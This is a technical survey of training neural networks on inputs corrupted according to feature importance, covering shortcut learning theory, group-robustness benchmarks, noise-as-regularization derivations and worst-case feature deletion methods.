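# Corrupting Inputs by Estimated Importance to Make Neural Networks Robust to Spurious Features

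## Spurious features, manipulable features and corrupted training data

Importance-guided corruption is a way of training neural networks on deliberately damaged inputs. A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the name of the bird in each, by adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels. This training does not distinguish the part of an input that determines the label from a part that merely tends to accompany it. So researchers mask, blur, delete or replace pieces of the training inputs while keeping the labels, which makes the altered pieces worse guides to the answer. They alter some pieces more than others, according to a score for how much each piece matters. They hope the network will come to ignore cues that work only by accident, or that somebody can tamper with. It is easy to see how this could work for one known cue in a small table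 of data. Success is much less certain for a standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, where many of the 150,528 numbers can carry the same accidental cue.

### Core, spurious and manipulable features

A core feature is a part of the input whose link to the label holds in deployment as well as in training, such as the bird's body in a photograph of a gull. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in training but may not in deployment. The sea behind the gull is a spurious feature, because gulls can also be photographed on lawns. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues) formalizes this by splitting the input $x$ into a core part $x_c$, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and testing, and a spurious part $x_s$, whose distribution given the label changes.

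The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, found a unit in an image network that responds to flowers, which are core for the class "daisy" but only part of the background for "monarch butterfly".

A manipulable feature is a part of the input that an interested party can change without changing the true label. For example, the author of a malicious program can append padding bytes that the computer never executes. The program does the same harm, but a classifier that reads raw bytes receives a different file.

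Watermarks can enter training data by accident or on purpose. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) imitates an accident, such as a hospital scanner leaving a mark, by stamping symbols on chest X-rays, one symbol for each of five diagnoses. It stamps 90% of the training images, and the symbols match the diagnoses in 90% of those. One test set then has the symbol on the positive images and another has it on the negative ones, so a model that relies on the symbol scores very well on the first and very badly on the second. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) adds watermarks deliberately. Every aeroplane image carries a handwritten zero, the number of its class, so that a network trained on the images can succeed by reading the digits.

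Spurious and manipulable features call for different tests. A spurious feature may change by accident, for example when a clinic buys a new scanner, and a test set from that scanner gives a fair idea of how much performance drops. An attacker changes a manipulable feature to make the model fail and will choose the most harmful change available, so average performance on a new data set overstates the model's robustness. A feature can also be spurious without being manipulable in practice. One example is a patient's sex, which Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, treat as the shortcut when a network looks for fluid around the lungs.

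### Why ordinary training takes the shortcut

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes average loss on the training data. If the core feature is noisy, a spurious feature adds information, and a model that uses both really is the best predictor of the training labels. The harder case to explain is the one where the core feature fixes the label by itself. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a small example of it. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input is

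$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,].$$

The first coordinate is $B = 10$ times a shortcut $z$ that agrees with the label 90% of the time. The second is a core feature equal to the label, and $\delta$ is 298 coordinates of noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got every training example right, but it scored below 40%, worse than chance, on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

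When a straight boundary can separate the classes, many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent on the usual loss converges to the max-margin one: the smallest weights that put every training example at least a fixed distance on the right side of the boundary. Because of the factor $B$, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut adds as much margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The shortcut gets roughly 100 exceptions wrong, and the model uses the noise to correct them. Its weights on the noise are a multiple of the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. In $d$ dimensions, this raises the margin of each exception in proportion to $d$, while the disturbance to all other examples grows only as $\sqrt{d}$.

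In that construction, raising the margin of $k$ exceptions by $m$ by memorizing them takes a noise weight vector of length about $m\sqrt{k/d}$, so quadrupling the number of noise dimensions $d$ halves the required length. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when $d$ and $B$ are large enough and there are few enough exceptions, and that this can happen even with fewer parameters than examples. They also prove that, with fewer dimensions than examples, a linear model that gives every training example the same margin must use only the core feature. This points to the preference for large margins as the cause of the reliance on the shortcut.

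Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, give a similar explanation for the case where core features are noisy. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority examples, where the feature disagrees with the label, and the squared length of its weight vector grows with their number $n_{\min}$. A model that uses the core feature has to memorize a constant fraction of all $n$ examples. When $n_{\min}$ is much smaller than $n$, the spurious model has the shorter weight vector, and training tends toward it. In their simulation, with 3,000 examples and 200 input dimensions, the best small model had 28.5% error on its worst group of examples and very large models had about 55%, even though the training objective gave rare groups extra weight.

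They then replaced the spurious coordinates with noise centred on zero, and large models stopped doing worse than small ones. This was corruption under ideal conditions, because the experimenters knew which coordinates were spurious and destroyed all of the signal in them.

Networks can also come to rely on a spurious feature because they learn it faster. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network trained on labels that depend on whether two binary coordinates agree. A third, spurious coordinate matches the label in a majority of examples. Neither core coordinate predicts the label alone, so the core feature is harder to learn. Training amplifies the spurious coordinate exponentially fast. Once the majority examples have comfortable margins, the loss provides little further gradient, and the core feature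 stays suppressed. After roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn the core rule alone, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority. The proof requires the minority's share of the data to approach zero as the dimension grows. Preliminary simulations suggest that when this share is fixed, the network eventually learns the core rule but also retains the spurious one.

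*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that a network's use of a feature depends on its predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the training label, and its availability, meaning how easily the network can extract it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) likens learning to compressing the labels, where a complicated rule is worthwhile only if there are enough labels for the compression it provides to outweigh its extra length. More data can therefore move a learner from a simple shortcut to a complex core feature, but it can also move the learner to a complex cue that is as unreliable as the shortcut.

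### What many dimensions add

High-dimensional data makes memorization easy, and it also produces features that correlate with the label by chance. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) take gene measurements from 90 people and try to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other readings. A standard selection method picks 25 of those readings, and the fitted values have a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. Judging that result requires knowing how well the best 25 of 47,292 irrelevant variables would do. If the variables were independent of one another and of the target, the single best would have a correlation of between 0.4 and 0.5 with the target in a sample that small. That variable would get a high score if features were scored by their correlation with the label.

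Many weak features can also predict a label better together than one strong feature does. In a toy model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), also presented in *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), one strong feature matches the label $y$ 90% of the time, and $d$ weak features each have mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, any one weak feature predicts the label about 51% of the time, but their average predicts it 99.9% of the time, so a model trained for accuracy will use them and neglect the strong one. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) points out that an attacker who can shift every weak feature by $2\eta$, here 0.06, reverses all their means, and accuracy falls below 1%. These weak features are manipulable rather than spurious, because they keep predicting the label unless someone alters them.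 The number of dimensions an attacker can change also matters in real image models, and *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies it by confining the attacker to a subspace of the input.

Real spurious cues also occur in related groups. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, so that the JPEG settings depended on the class, a difference nobody would notice by eye. The stronger they made this link, the better the trained network's internal features predicted not only the JPEG settings but also resizing, camera make and aperture, which they had not tied to anything. Someone trying to mask a single shortcut in such data would have trouble locating it.

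Tuning a model on held-out data from the same source also doesn't reveal reliance on a spurious feature, and can increase it. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) measure this reliance by replacing an input's core part with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. Linear regression with enough data and no penalty on large weights shows no such reliance on average. Adding a penalty often improves ordinary test performance, but they prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty.

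### Ways to corrupt an input

Most corruptions of a list of numbers fit one formula. For feature $j$,

$$x'_j = (1 - m_j)\,x_j + m_j r_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j,$$

where $m_j$ is 0 or 1, $r_j$ is a substitute value, $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise and $\sigma_j$ sets its strength. Masking sets $m_j = 1$ and $r_j$ to zero or a neutral grey. Added noise leaves $m_j$ at 0 and raises $\sigma_j$. Replacement takes $r_j$ from another example, so that the gull gets somebody else's background. In a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, the counterpart of masking is to delete an edge. The importance score enters through $\sigma_j$ or through the probability that $m_j = 1$. How each choice alters the weight a model gives the feature is a matter of some algebra, which depends on the type of noise.

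Müller and Berens survey methods used in practice, such as segmenting and masking the regions that hold a shortcut, or swapping shortcut features between examples during training. They also list MixUp, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Both normally blend the labels as well, so they are not corruption in the strict sense, which leaves the label unchanged. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a newer practice in which generative models change a background or an irrelevant phrase in the input, and a second model filters the results. Corruption depends on the original label still being true after the edit. If the edit removes a gull along with the sea behind it, the network is trained to label an empty picture "gull".

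### Five meanings of "importance"

Papers on the subject all speak of importance and mean at least five different things by it.

| What the score measures | One way to compute it | The sea behind a gull | What to corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a structure | Number of edges at a node | No score, as a photograph has no edges | Low scores |
| Statistical link to the label | Correlation across the training set | High | Low scores if the worry is noise, high if it is shortcuts |
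| The trained model's reliance | Change in output when the feature changes | High after ordinary training | High scores |
| A person's judgement of relevance | An annotator's outline of the object | Low | Low scores |
| Ease of manipulation | What a change would cost an attacker | High | High scores |

Corrupting the unimportant parts therefore removes the sea if a person scored importance, but protects it if the score came from a correlation. Corrupting the important parts removes the sea if the score measures the model's reliance, but it also removes the gull wherever the model relies on the gull. A study by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often that would happen. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they had people judge the five internal features that contributed most to the network's answer. Of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature, 630 were spurious, so a rule that corrupted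 whatever this network relied on most would have corrupted core features about seven times in eight. ImageNet was not built around a shortcut, and the share would differ in a data set that was.

*Peel, Don't Whack* notes, citing earlier work, that two causal models can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature is stable. A feature's correlation with the label and how much a model trained on those labels relies on it both come from the training data, so better scoring based on either cannot identify the stable feature without a further assumption, such as that shortcuts are simpler than core features. An outline drawn by a person adds knowledge from outside the data, as does a list of the bytes an attacker can change.

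### Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds and CelebA

A model that relies on a shortcut can still have high average accuracy, because the shortcut works for most examples. Researchers therefore usually divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) set up the two image benchmarks that most later work uses.

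Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

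An ordinary ERM network reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks had fitted almost every training example in every group, so the low worst-group accuracy appears only on new images.

The standard comparison is group distributionally robust optimization, or GroupDRO, which replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

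$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ for the loss and $\hat P_g$ for the training examples in group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales the training steps by it. If a network can fit every training example, even the worst group's training loss is close to zero, which leaves GroupDRO little to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine GroupDRO with a strong penalty on large network weights, or stop training early.

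GroupDRO needs a group label for every training example, so somebody has to know the shortcut and mark it. Methods that train without these labels often still use them in validation to choose their settings, and the balanced validation set of Waterbirds makes that choice easier than it would be in ordinary use. The number of groups also doubles with every additional binary feature. Sagawa and colleagues tried five such features with a binary label on CelebA, which gives 64 groups. Twenty features would give more than two million groups, about thirteen for every image in the training set.

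## How corrupting a feature changes the weight a model gives it

For a linear model, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect of corruption. Such a model multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results, and training with squared loss minimizes the average of $(y - \sum_j w_j x_j)^2$. Suppose that each time an example comes up in training, feature $j$ receives fresh noise $\sigma_j \varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ has mean zero and variance 1 and the noise on different features is independent. The model's error on the example is then

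$$\Big(y - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big) - \sum_j w_j \sigma_j \varepsilon_j .$$

Squaring this and averaging over the noise makes all the cross terms vanish, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\big(y - \sum_j w_j x'_j\big)^2\Big] = \Big(y - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)^2 + \sum_j \sigma_j^2 w_j^2 .$$

Training on noisy inputs amounts to training on clean inputs with a penalty on each squared weight. The variance of the noise on a feature sets the penalty on that feature's weight. Equal noise on every feature gives ridge regression, a standard method for keeping weights small. If the noise instead depends on each feature's importance score, each weight gets its own penalty.

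Masking has a similar effect. Suppose training sets feature $j$ to zero with probability $q_j$ and otherwise divides it by $1 - q_j$, so that its average stays the same. The corrupted feature then has variance $x_j^2\, q_j/(1-q_j)$, and the added penalty is

$$\sum_j \frac{q_j}{1-q_j}\, x_j^2 w_j^2 .$$

The factor multiplying $x_j^2 w_j^2$ is 1 when a feature is masked half the time and 9 when it is masked 90% of the time. In *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed that with squared loss and independent noise, only the mean and variance of each corrupted feature matter. They could therefore solve directly for the weights that would be best over infinitely many corrupted copies, without generating any.

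### One core and one spurious feature

A small example shows how much noise it takes to change a model's preference. Its numbers come from direct calculation, not from a published experiment. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. The core feature is $y$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature is $y$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, so in training the spurious feature is the better guide. Corruption adds further noise of variance $\lambda$ to the spurious feature. The average loss is

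$$(1 - w_c - w_s)^2 + w_c^2 + (0.25 + \lambda)\, w_s^2 ,$$

and setting its derivatives to zero gives

$$w_c = \frac{1}{2 + 1/(0.25+\lambda)}, \qquad w_s = \frac{w_c}{0.25 + \lambda}.$$

The table gives these weights and the model's accuracy on uncorrupted test inputs, both when the spurious feature still agrees with the label and when its link to the label has reversed.

| Added noise variance $\lambda$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Accuracy, link holds | Accuracy, link reversed |
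|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| 3.75 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 89.3% | 77.2% |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The weights are equal at $\lambda = 0.75$, where both features have a total noise variance of 1. Beyond that, the spurious weight shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$ and reaches zero only in the limit. The core weight rises at the same time because the corrupted spurious feature provides less information. As long as the spurious feature still predicts the label, a model that ignores it is less accurate than one that uses it (84.1% versus 98.7%).

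The corruption must be uneven to make the core feature more influential than the spurious one. Adding the same noise to both features would make the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight $(1+\lambda)/(0.25+\lambda)$, which falls from 4 toward 1 as the noise grows but never below 1.

The effect of masking also depends on whether the surviving values are rescaled. People who black out part of a photograph normally leave the remaining pixels unchanged instead of dividing them by $1 - q_j$. A linear model then learns its spurious weight only from the examples in which the feature survives. As $q$ approaches 1 in the example above, the spurious weight falls from 0.667 only to 0.4, while the core weight rises to 0.5. That model would be right about 57% of the time on intact test inputs with the spurious link reversed.

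Masking might not reduce a flexible network's reliance on a shortcut. If the network can tell masked features from intact ones, it can learn a separate rule for masked inputs and still use the shortcut in deployment, where the features are intact. Added noise and values taken from other examples are harder to detect than a grey patch, which is a reason to prefer them.

### A hundred copies of the same cue

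In an image, the spurious cue usually spans many input values. Suppose there are 100 spurious features, each equal to $y$ plus its own independent noise of variance 0.25, alongside the same core feature. The model can average the 100 copies, which reduces their noise variance to 0.0025. Without corruption, the best weight on the core feature is 0.0025, and the weights on the copies sum to 0.995.

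Adding independent noise of variance $\lambda$ to every copy does little, because the model averages that noise away too. The average has noise variance $(0.25 + \lambda)/100$, and the core feature outweighs the copies combined only when this variance exceeds 1, which requires $\lambda > 99.75$. The added noise then has a standard deviation of about 10, compared with a signal of size 1. At $\lambda = 0.75$, which equalized the weights when there was one copy, the hundred copies together still have 100 times the weight of the core feature.

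If all copies receive the same random noise, averaging them doesn't reduce it. The noise variance of the average is $0.0025 + \lambda$, and the core feature gets equal weight at $\lambda = 0.9975$. With $m$ copies, equalizing the weights takes a variance of $m - 0.25$ if the noise is independent, but never more than 1 if it is shared. Similarly, with rescaling, masking the copies independently equalizes the weights only when each is hidden 98.8% of the time, while masking them all together does so when they are hidden about half the time.

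The difference comes from the noise's covariance matrix $S$, because the penalty is $w^\top S w$. Independent noise gives a penalty of $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$, which a model can reduce from $\lambda W^2$ to $\lambda W^2/100$ by spreading a total weight $W$ evenly over 100 copies of a feature. Shared noise gives $\lambda (\sum_j w_j)^2 = \lambda W^2$ however the model divides the weight. The corruption therefore has to be correlated across features that depend on each other, which requires knowing or estimating which features those are.

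The copies vary together, so the data have a variance of about 100 along their shared direction, and independent noise needs a comparable variance to hide that direction. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) has a related result for the gradients that train a neural network. Adding noise of variance $\tau^2$ to every input raises the data's variance by $\tau^2$ in every direction, and only sufficiently strong noise suppresses the contribution of the dominant data directions to the gradient.

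Importance scores that consider one feature at a time also underestimate redundant features. Each of the 100 copies has a weight of about 0.01, only four times that of the core feature, but together they have 400 times its weight. Deleting any one copy changes the model's average output by about 1%, so a test that deletes one feature at a time would rate every copy as nearly irrelevant.

### From squared loss to logistic loss

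Most classifiers train with logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\, w\cdot x})$, which has no exact penalty formula of this kind. The two-feature example still works out exactly, because the Gaussian noise makes the true log-odds of the label linear in the features:

$$2\,x_c + \frac{2}{0.25+\lambda}\,x_s .$$

The weights are 2 and 8 without corruption and cross at $\lambda = 0.75$, as before. The core weight now stays at 2 instead of rising as it did under squared loss. Any model flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss on the noisy data, including a deep network, computes this function.

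For other data, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived an approximation. Dropout is a technique that sets randomly chosen features, or units inside a network, to zero during training. They expanded the logistic loss to second order and found that masking every feature with probability $\delta$, with rescaling, adds approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \sum_i \sum_j p_i(1-p_i)\, x_{ij}^2\, w_j^2 ,$$

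where $i$ runs over the training examples and $p_i$ is the model's predicted probability that example $i$ is positive. The approximation is generally accurate, but it underestimates the true penalty when predictions are very confident.

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when the model gives both classes a probability of 50%, and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident. A feature that makes the model confident therefore reduces its own penalty. The penalty on a feature is also zero on every example where the feature is zero, so rare features are penalized little. Wager and colleagues tested this by putting all the signal in 50 features, each active 4% of the time, and adding 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout reached 73% accuracy on test examples where a useful feature was active, while an equal penalty on all squared weights reached 66%. Over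 all test examples, most of which held no signal, dropout reached 55% and the equal penalty 53%.

That light penalty is useful for a rare word that reveals what a document is about. But masking all features at the same rate would penalize a hospital's mark just as lightly if the mark appeared on few X-rays and predicted the diagnosis whenever it appeared. The penalty doesn't depend on the labels, as Wager and colleagues point out, so it contains no information about which features are core.

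Van der Maaten and colleagues took a different route and replaced the average logistic loss with an upper bound. For masking without rescaling, the bound for one example is

$$\log\Big(1 + \prod_j \big[\,q_j + (1-q_j)\,e^{-y w_j x_j}\big]\Big).$$

Feature $j$ can't push its factor in the product below $q_j$, however large its weight. A feature masked 90% of the time can reduce the product by at most 10%, so the model needs many features to get a low loss. On reviews of four kinds of Amazon products, with about 2,000 training reviews each, this method cut test errors by up to 22%, and masking rates around 80% tended to work best. The formula allows a different rate $q_j$ for each feature, and van der Maaten and colleagues suggest setting these rates from the known reliability of sensors. But they used the same rate for every feature in their experiments, so the results show that random masking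 helps on ordinary test data, but not whether guided masking removes a shortcut.

All these formulas describe the loss averaged over the noise. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) cite experiments by Wei and colleagues in which dropout noise during gradient descent had a further effect that the averaged loss does not capture.

### What carries over to deep networks

In a deep network no single weight belongs to a feature, but the network's output $f(x)$ has a slope with respect to each input. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded the squared loss for small input noise and obtained a penalty on squared slopes. A second term, which involves the curvature of $f$, drops out at the minimum for a sufficiently flexible network and a large data set. With a separate noise variance for each input, the penalty becomes

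$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2 \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

averaged over the training data. For a linear model the slope is $w_j$, which gives the earlier formula again. Corruptions that shift the average value of an input behave differently. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) expands the loss under random pixel corruption and finds a first-order term, which depends on the loss's slope with respect to the input, as well as a curvature term.

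Bishop's penalty applies only to the network's slopes at the training inputs. A network can have zero slope there and still change its prediction when a lawn replaces the sea behind a gull, because that replacement changes the pixels by much more than the noise did. Small noise can therefore make a network insensitive to slight changes in a background without making it ignore the background.

*Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for deep networks when noise affects many inputs together. Small noise with covariance $S$ adds a penalty on the network's sensitivity along the directions in which the noise varies. For one output and squared loss, this penalty is approximately $g^\top S g$, where $g$ is the list of the output's slopes with respect to the inputs. The approximation holds if the network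 is nearly linear along those directions or its predictions are nearly correct.

Ballyk and colleagues applied this to magnetic recordings of one person's brain activity while the person imagined the digits 0 to 9. Eye movements and heartbeats disturb many sensors at once, so they separated those disturbances from the recordings and added back disturbances from other, randomly chosen trials at realistic strengths. With recordings averaged over ten repetitions, this raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 73.0% to 76.3%. Ordinary white noise gave 74.7%, but the standard errors were above one percentage point, so the difference is too small to show that the structured noise is better. White noise did about as well as structured noise on a simpler network, and neither improved the convolutional network on single recordings. This experiment therefore gives weaker support than the theory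 does for using noise that follows the dependencies among inputs.

Stronger masking does not always produce a stronger penalty in a deep network. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) defines the dropout penalty as the difference between the training objective with dropout and the ordinary training loss. This penalty is never negative in a linear or logistic model, but in a deep network it can be negative, it depends on the labels, and it often fails to rise steadily with the dropout rate. Anyone who increases the masking of a suspected shortcut therefore has to check that the network relies on it less.

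Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tested extreme corruption in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. They replaced most pixels of the training images with random values, then tested the networks on clean images. They did this with three collections of small greyscale images, showing handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. With 80% of the pixels replaced, the networks still classified about 70% or more of the test images correctly in each collection, compared with 10% for guessing.

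Their explanation is that a very wide network trained on such data compares a test image with the average training image of each class. To leading order, the score for class $i$ is proportional to

$$(1-p)\sum_k x_k\,\big(\bar x^{\,i}_k - \bar x_k\big),$$

where $p$ is the share of pixels replaced, $x_k$ is a pixel of the test image, $\bar x^{\,i}_k$ is that pixel's average in class $i$ and $\bar x_k$ its average over all classes. The rule holds for any depth and many activation functions. In experiments designed to match the theory's assumptions, it predicted the networks' accuracy well when more than about 90% of the pixels were noise.

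This rule includes any spurious feature whose average differs between classes. In the two-feature example, both features have class averages of $+1$ and $-1$, so heavy corruption of everything would give them equal weight, and a hundred copies of the spurious feature would together have a hundred times the weight of the core feature. Tahmassebpur and colleagues use the same replacement rate for every pixel. Repeating their first-order argument with a separate rate $p_k$ for each feature would put a factor $1-p_k$ inside the sum. By that estimate, a hundred spurious copies replaced 99.9% of the time would together still have as much weight as one core feature replaced 90% of the time. The surprising robustness of networks to damaged inputs therefore also makes it hard to stop them from using a cue when traces of it remain in many features.

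### Deleting the features that help most

Random noise prepares a model for average damage, whereas *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) trains a classifier for the worst case. It assumes an adversary who knows the classifier's weights and can set up to $K$ features of each example to zero. Its motivating cases include camera pixels that fail and spammers who stop using a telltale word.

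They start from the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier whose training penalizes any margin below 1. The loss on an example is $[1 - y\,w\cdot x]_+$, where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Feature $j$ contributes $y w_j x_j$ to the margin, so the most harmful choice is to delete the $K$ features with the largest contributions. Writing $s_i(w)$ for the sum of those $K$ contributions in example $i$, the problem is

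$$\min_w \; \tfrac12 \|w\|^2 + C \sum_i \big[\,1 - y_i\, w\cdot x_i + s_i(w)\,\big]_+ ,$$

where $C$ sets how much the training errors count against the size of the weights. The term $s_i$ conceals a maximum over all possible deletions, and checking each of them would take too long. Globerson and Roweis use the fact that the sum of the $K$ largest numbers in a list equals the smallest possible value of $K z + \sum_j v_j$, where $z$ is a cutoff and $v_j \ge 0$ is at least the amount by which number $j$ exceeds it. For the numbers 5, 3 and 1 with $K = 2$, a cutoff of 3 gives $2 \times 3 + 2 = 8$, the sum of 5 and 3. The substitution turns the whole problem into a quadratic program:

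$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{w,t,z,v}\;& \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i [\,1 - y_i\,w\cdot x_i + t_i\,]_+ \\
\text{subject to }\;& t_i \ge K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij}, \quad z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_i w_j x_{ij}, \quad v_{ij}\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

Standard software can solve this for about a thousand examples with a thousand features. The method resembles training on corrupted data because its weight vector is a weighted sum of partly masked training examples, whereas an ordinary SVM's is a weighted sum of the original examples. The masking in each example adds up to $K$ whole features and falls on the features that contribute most to the correct answer. The method therefore measures a feature's importance by how much the model relies on it, and recomputes this for every example as the weights change.

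In a synthetic test with 20 features, the rule that generated the labels gave the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of $-2$. Globerson and Roweis trained their classifier to withstand $K = 1$ deleted feature, then deleted the first feature from a growing share of test examples. The SVM's error rose, while their classifier's error stayed roughly constant. They also tested 12 pairs of handwritten digits that an SVM separated poorly, training on 50 images of each digit and then deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random. Their classifier lost less accuracy than the SVM. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 pixels deleted, training for only $K = 25$ deletions worked best, because random deletions do less harm than worst-case ones.

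On a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 terms, the classifier beat the SVM even with nothing deleted. On 5,000 emails from one researcher's own mailbox, it beat the SVM up to about 20 deletions, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. Each spam classifier was trained on only 50 emails, so part of the gain may come from less overfitting.

Corrupting the most important features also risks removing core ones. In the digit images, which contain no planted shortcut, the adversary could delete 50 pixels, and the core features it removed made an eight look very much like a five.

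Redundancy makes worst-case deletion less effective, just as it does noise. With one core feature and 100 copies of a spurious feature, deleting any one feature hardly affects the copies' combined influence. An adversary who can delete 100 features can remove all the copies, but can equally remove the core feature and 99 copies, so the model has no reason to favor the core feature. Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary who deletes the same features from every example, which is closer to a shortcut that disappears when a model moves to a new hospital. That problem is convex too, but they found no efficient way to solve it except when the possible deletions are few enough to list.

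A reversed shortcut is also worse than a missing one, because deleting a feature that contributed 0.3 to the margin lowers the margin by 0.3, while reversing the feature's sign lowers it by 0.6. Adversarial training of deep networks uses the same minimax idea but lets the adversary change values as well as delete them.

Van der Maaten and colleagues compared random masking with Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method on the full set of handwritten digits. Random masking did better at every deletion rate, and with half the test pixels deleted, it reduced the error of logistic regression by 60%. They concluded that preparing for the average case is better. But their test deleted pixels at random, and they tuned each method on validation images with the same deletion rate, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better against someone who chooses what to delete.

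### Giving features different values and the adversary a budget

In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir (2008) give each feature an importance value $v_j$ and let an adversary delete any set of features whose values add up to at most a budget $N$. Features with higher values are harder to remove because deleting them uses more of the budget. The value can represent how informative a feature is or how much it costs to obtain, such as the price of a medical test.

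Let $J$ be the set of features that survive, $V(J)$ the sum of their values, and $P$ the total value of all features minus $N$. In the simpler form that Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, give in the later journal version, the classifier minimizes the average of the errors $\xi_i \ge 0$ over the training examples, subject to

$$y_i\Big(b + \sum_{j\in J} w_j x_{ij}\Big) \ge \frac{V(J)}{P} - \xi_i \quad \text{for every affordable deletion}, \qquad |w_j| \le C .$$

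The constant $b$ shifts the boundary. The right-hand side grows with $V(J)$, so the classifier has to be more confident when less is missing. For emails with 57 features of value 1 and a budget of 6, there are more than 36 million ways to use the whole budget on one email, and each requires its own constraint. Dekel and Shamir replace these constraints with a linear program whose size grows only with the number of examples times the number of features. The linear program is exact when all values are 0 or 1 and the budget is a whole number, and its error is bounded otherwise.

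The cap $|w_j| \le C$ replaces the usual penalty on squared weights. If one feature equals the label in training, a classifier with the usual penalty is likely to put most of its weight on that feature, and methods that favour weights of exactly zero concentrate the weight even more. Both kinds of classifier fail when the feature disappears. With a cap of 0.1 and features between $-1$ and $1$, a classifier needs at least ten features to reach a score of 1. Dekel and Shamir call weights spread over many features dense and compare them to a hedged bet. The cap also arose naturally in their proof of how well the classifier performs on new data.

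Their first experiment is close to a test of shortcut removal. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped 20% of the labels at random, and added two features that exactly copied the resulting label. The ordinary features had value 1 and the copies had value 10, so a budget of 20 was just enough to delete both copies. When one copy was missing at test time, neither their classifier nor an SVM made any errors. When both were missing, the SVM's error was 47.7%, close to guessing, and their classifier's was 22%, close to the 20% that the flipped labels make unavoidable. The SVM had learned almost nothing from the ordinary features, although they were available to it too.

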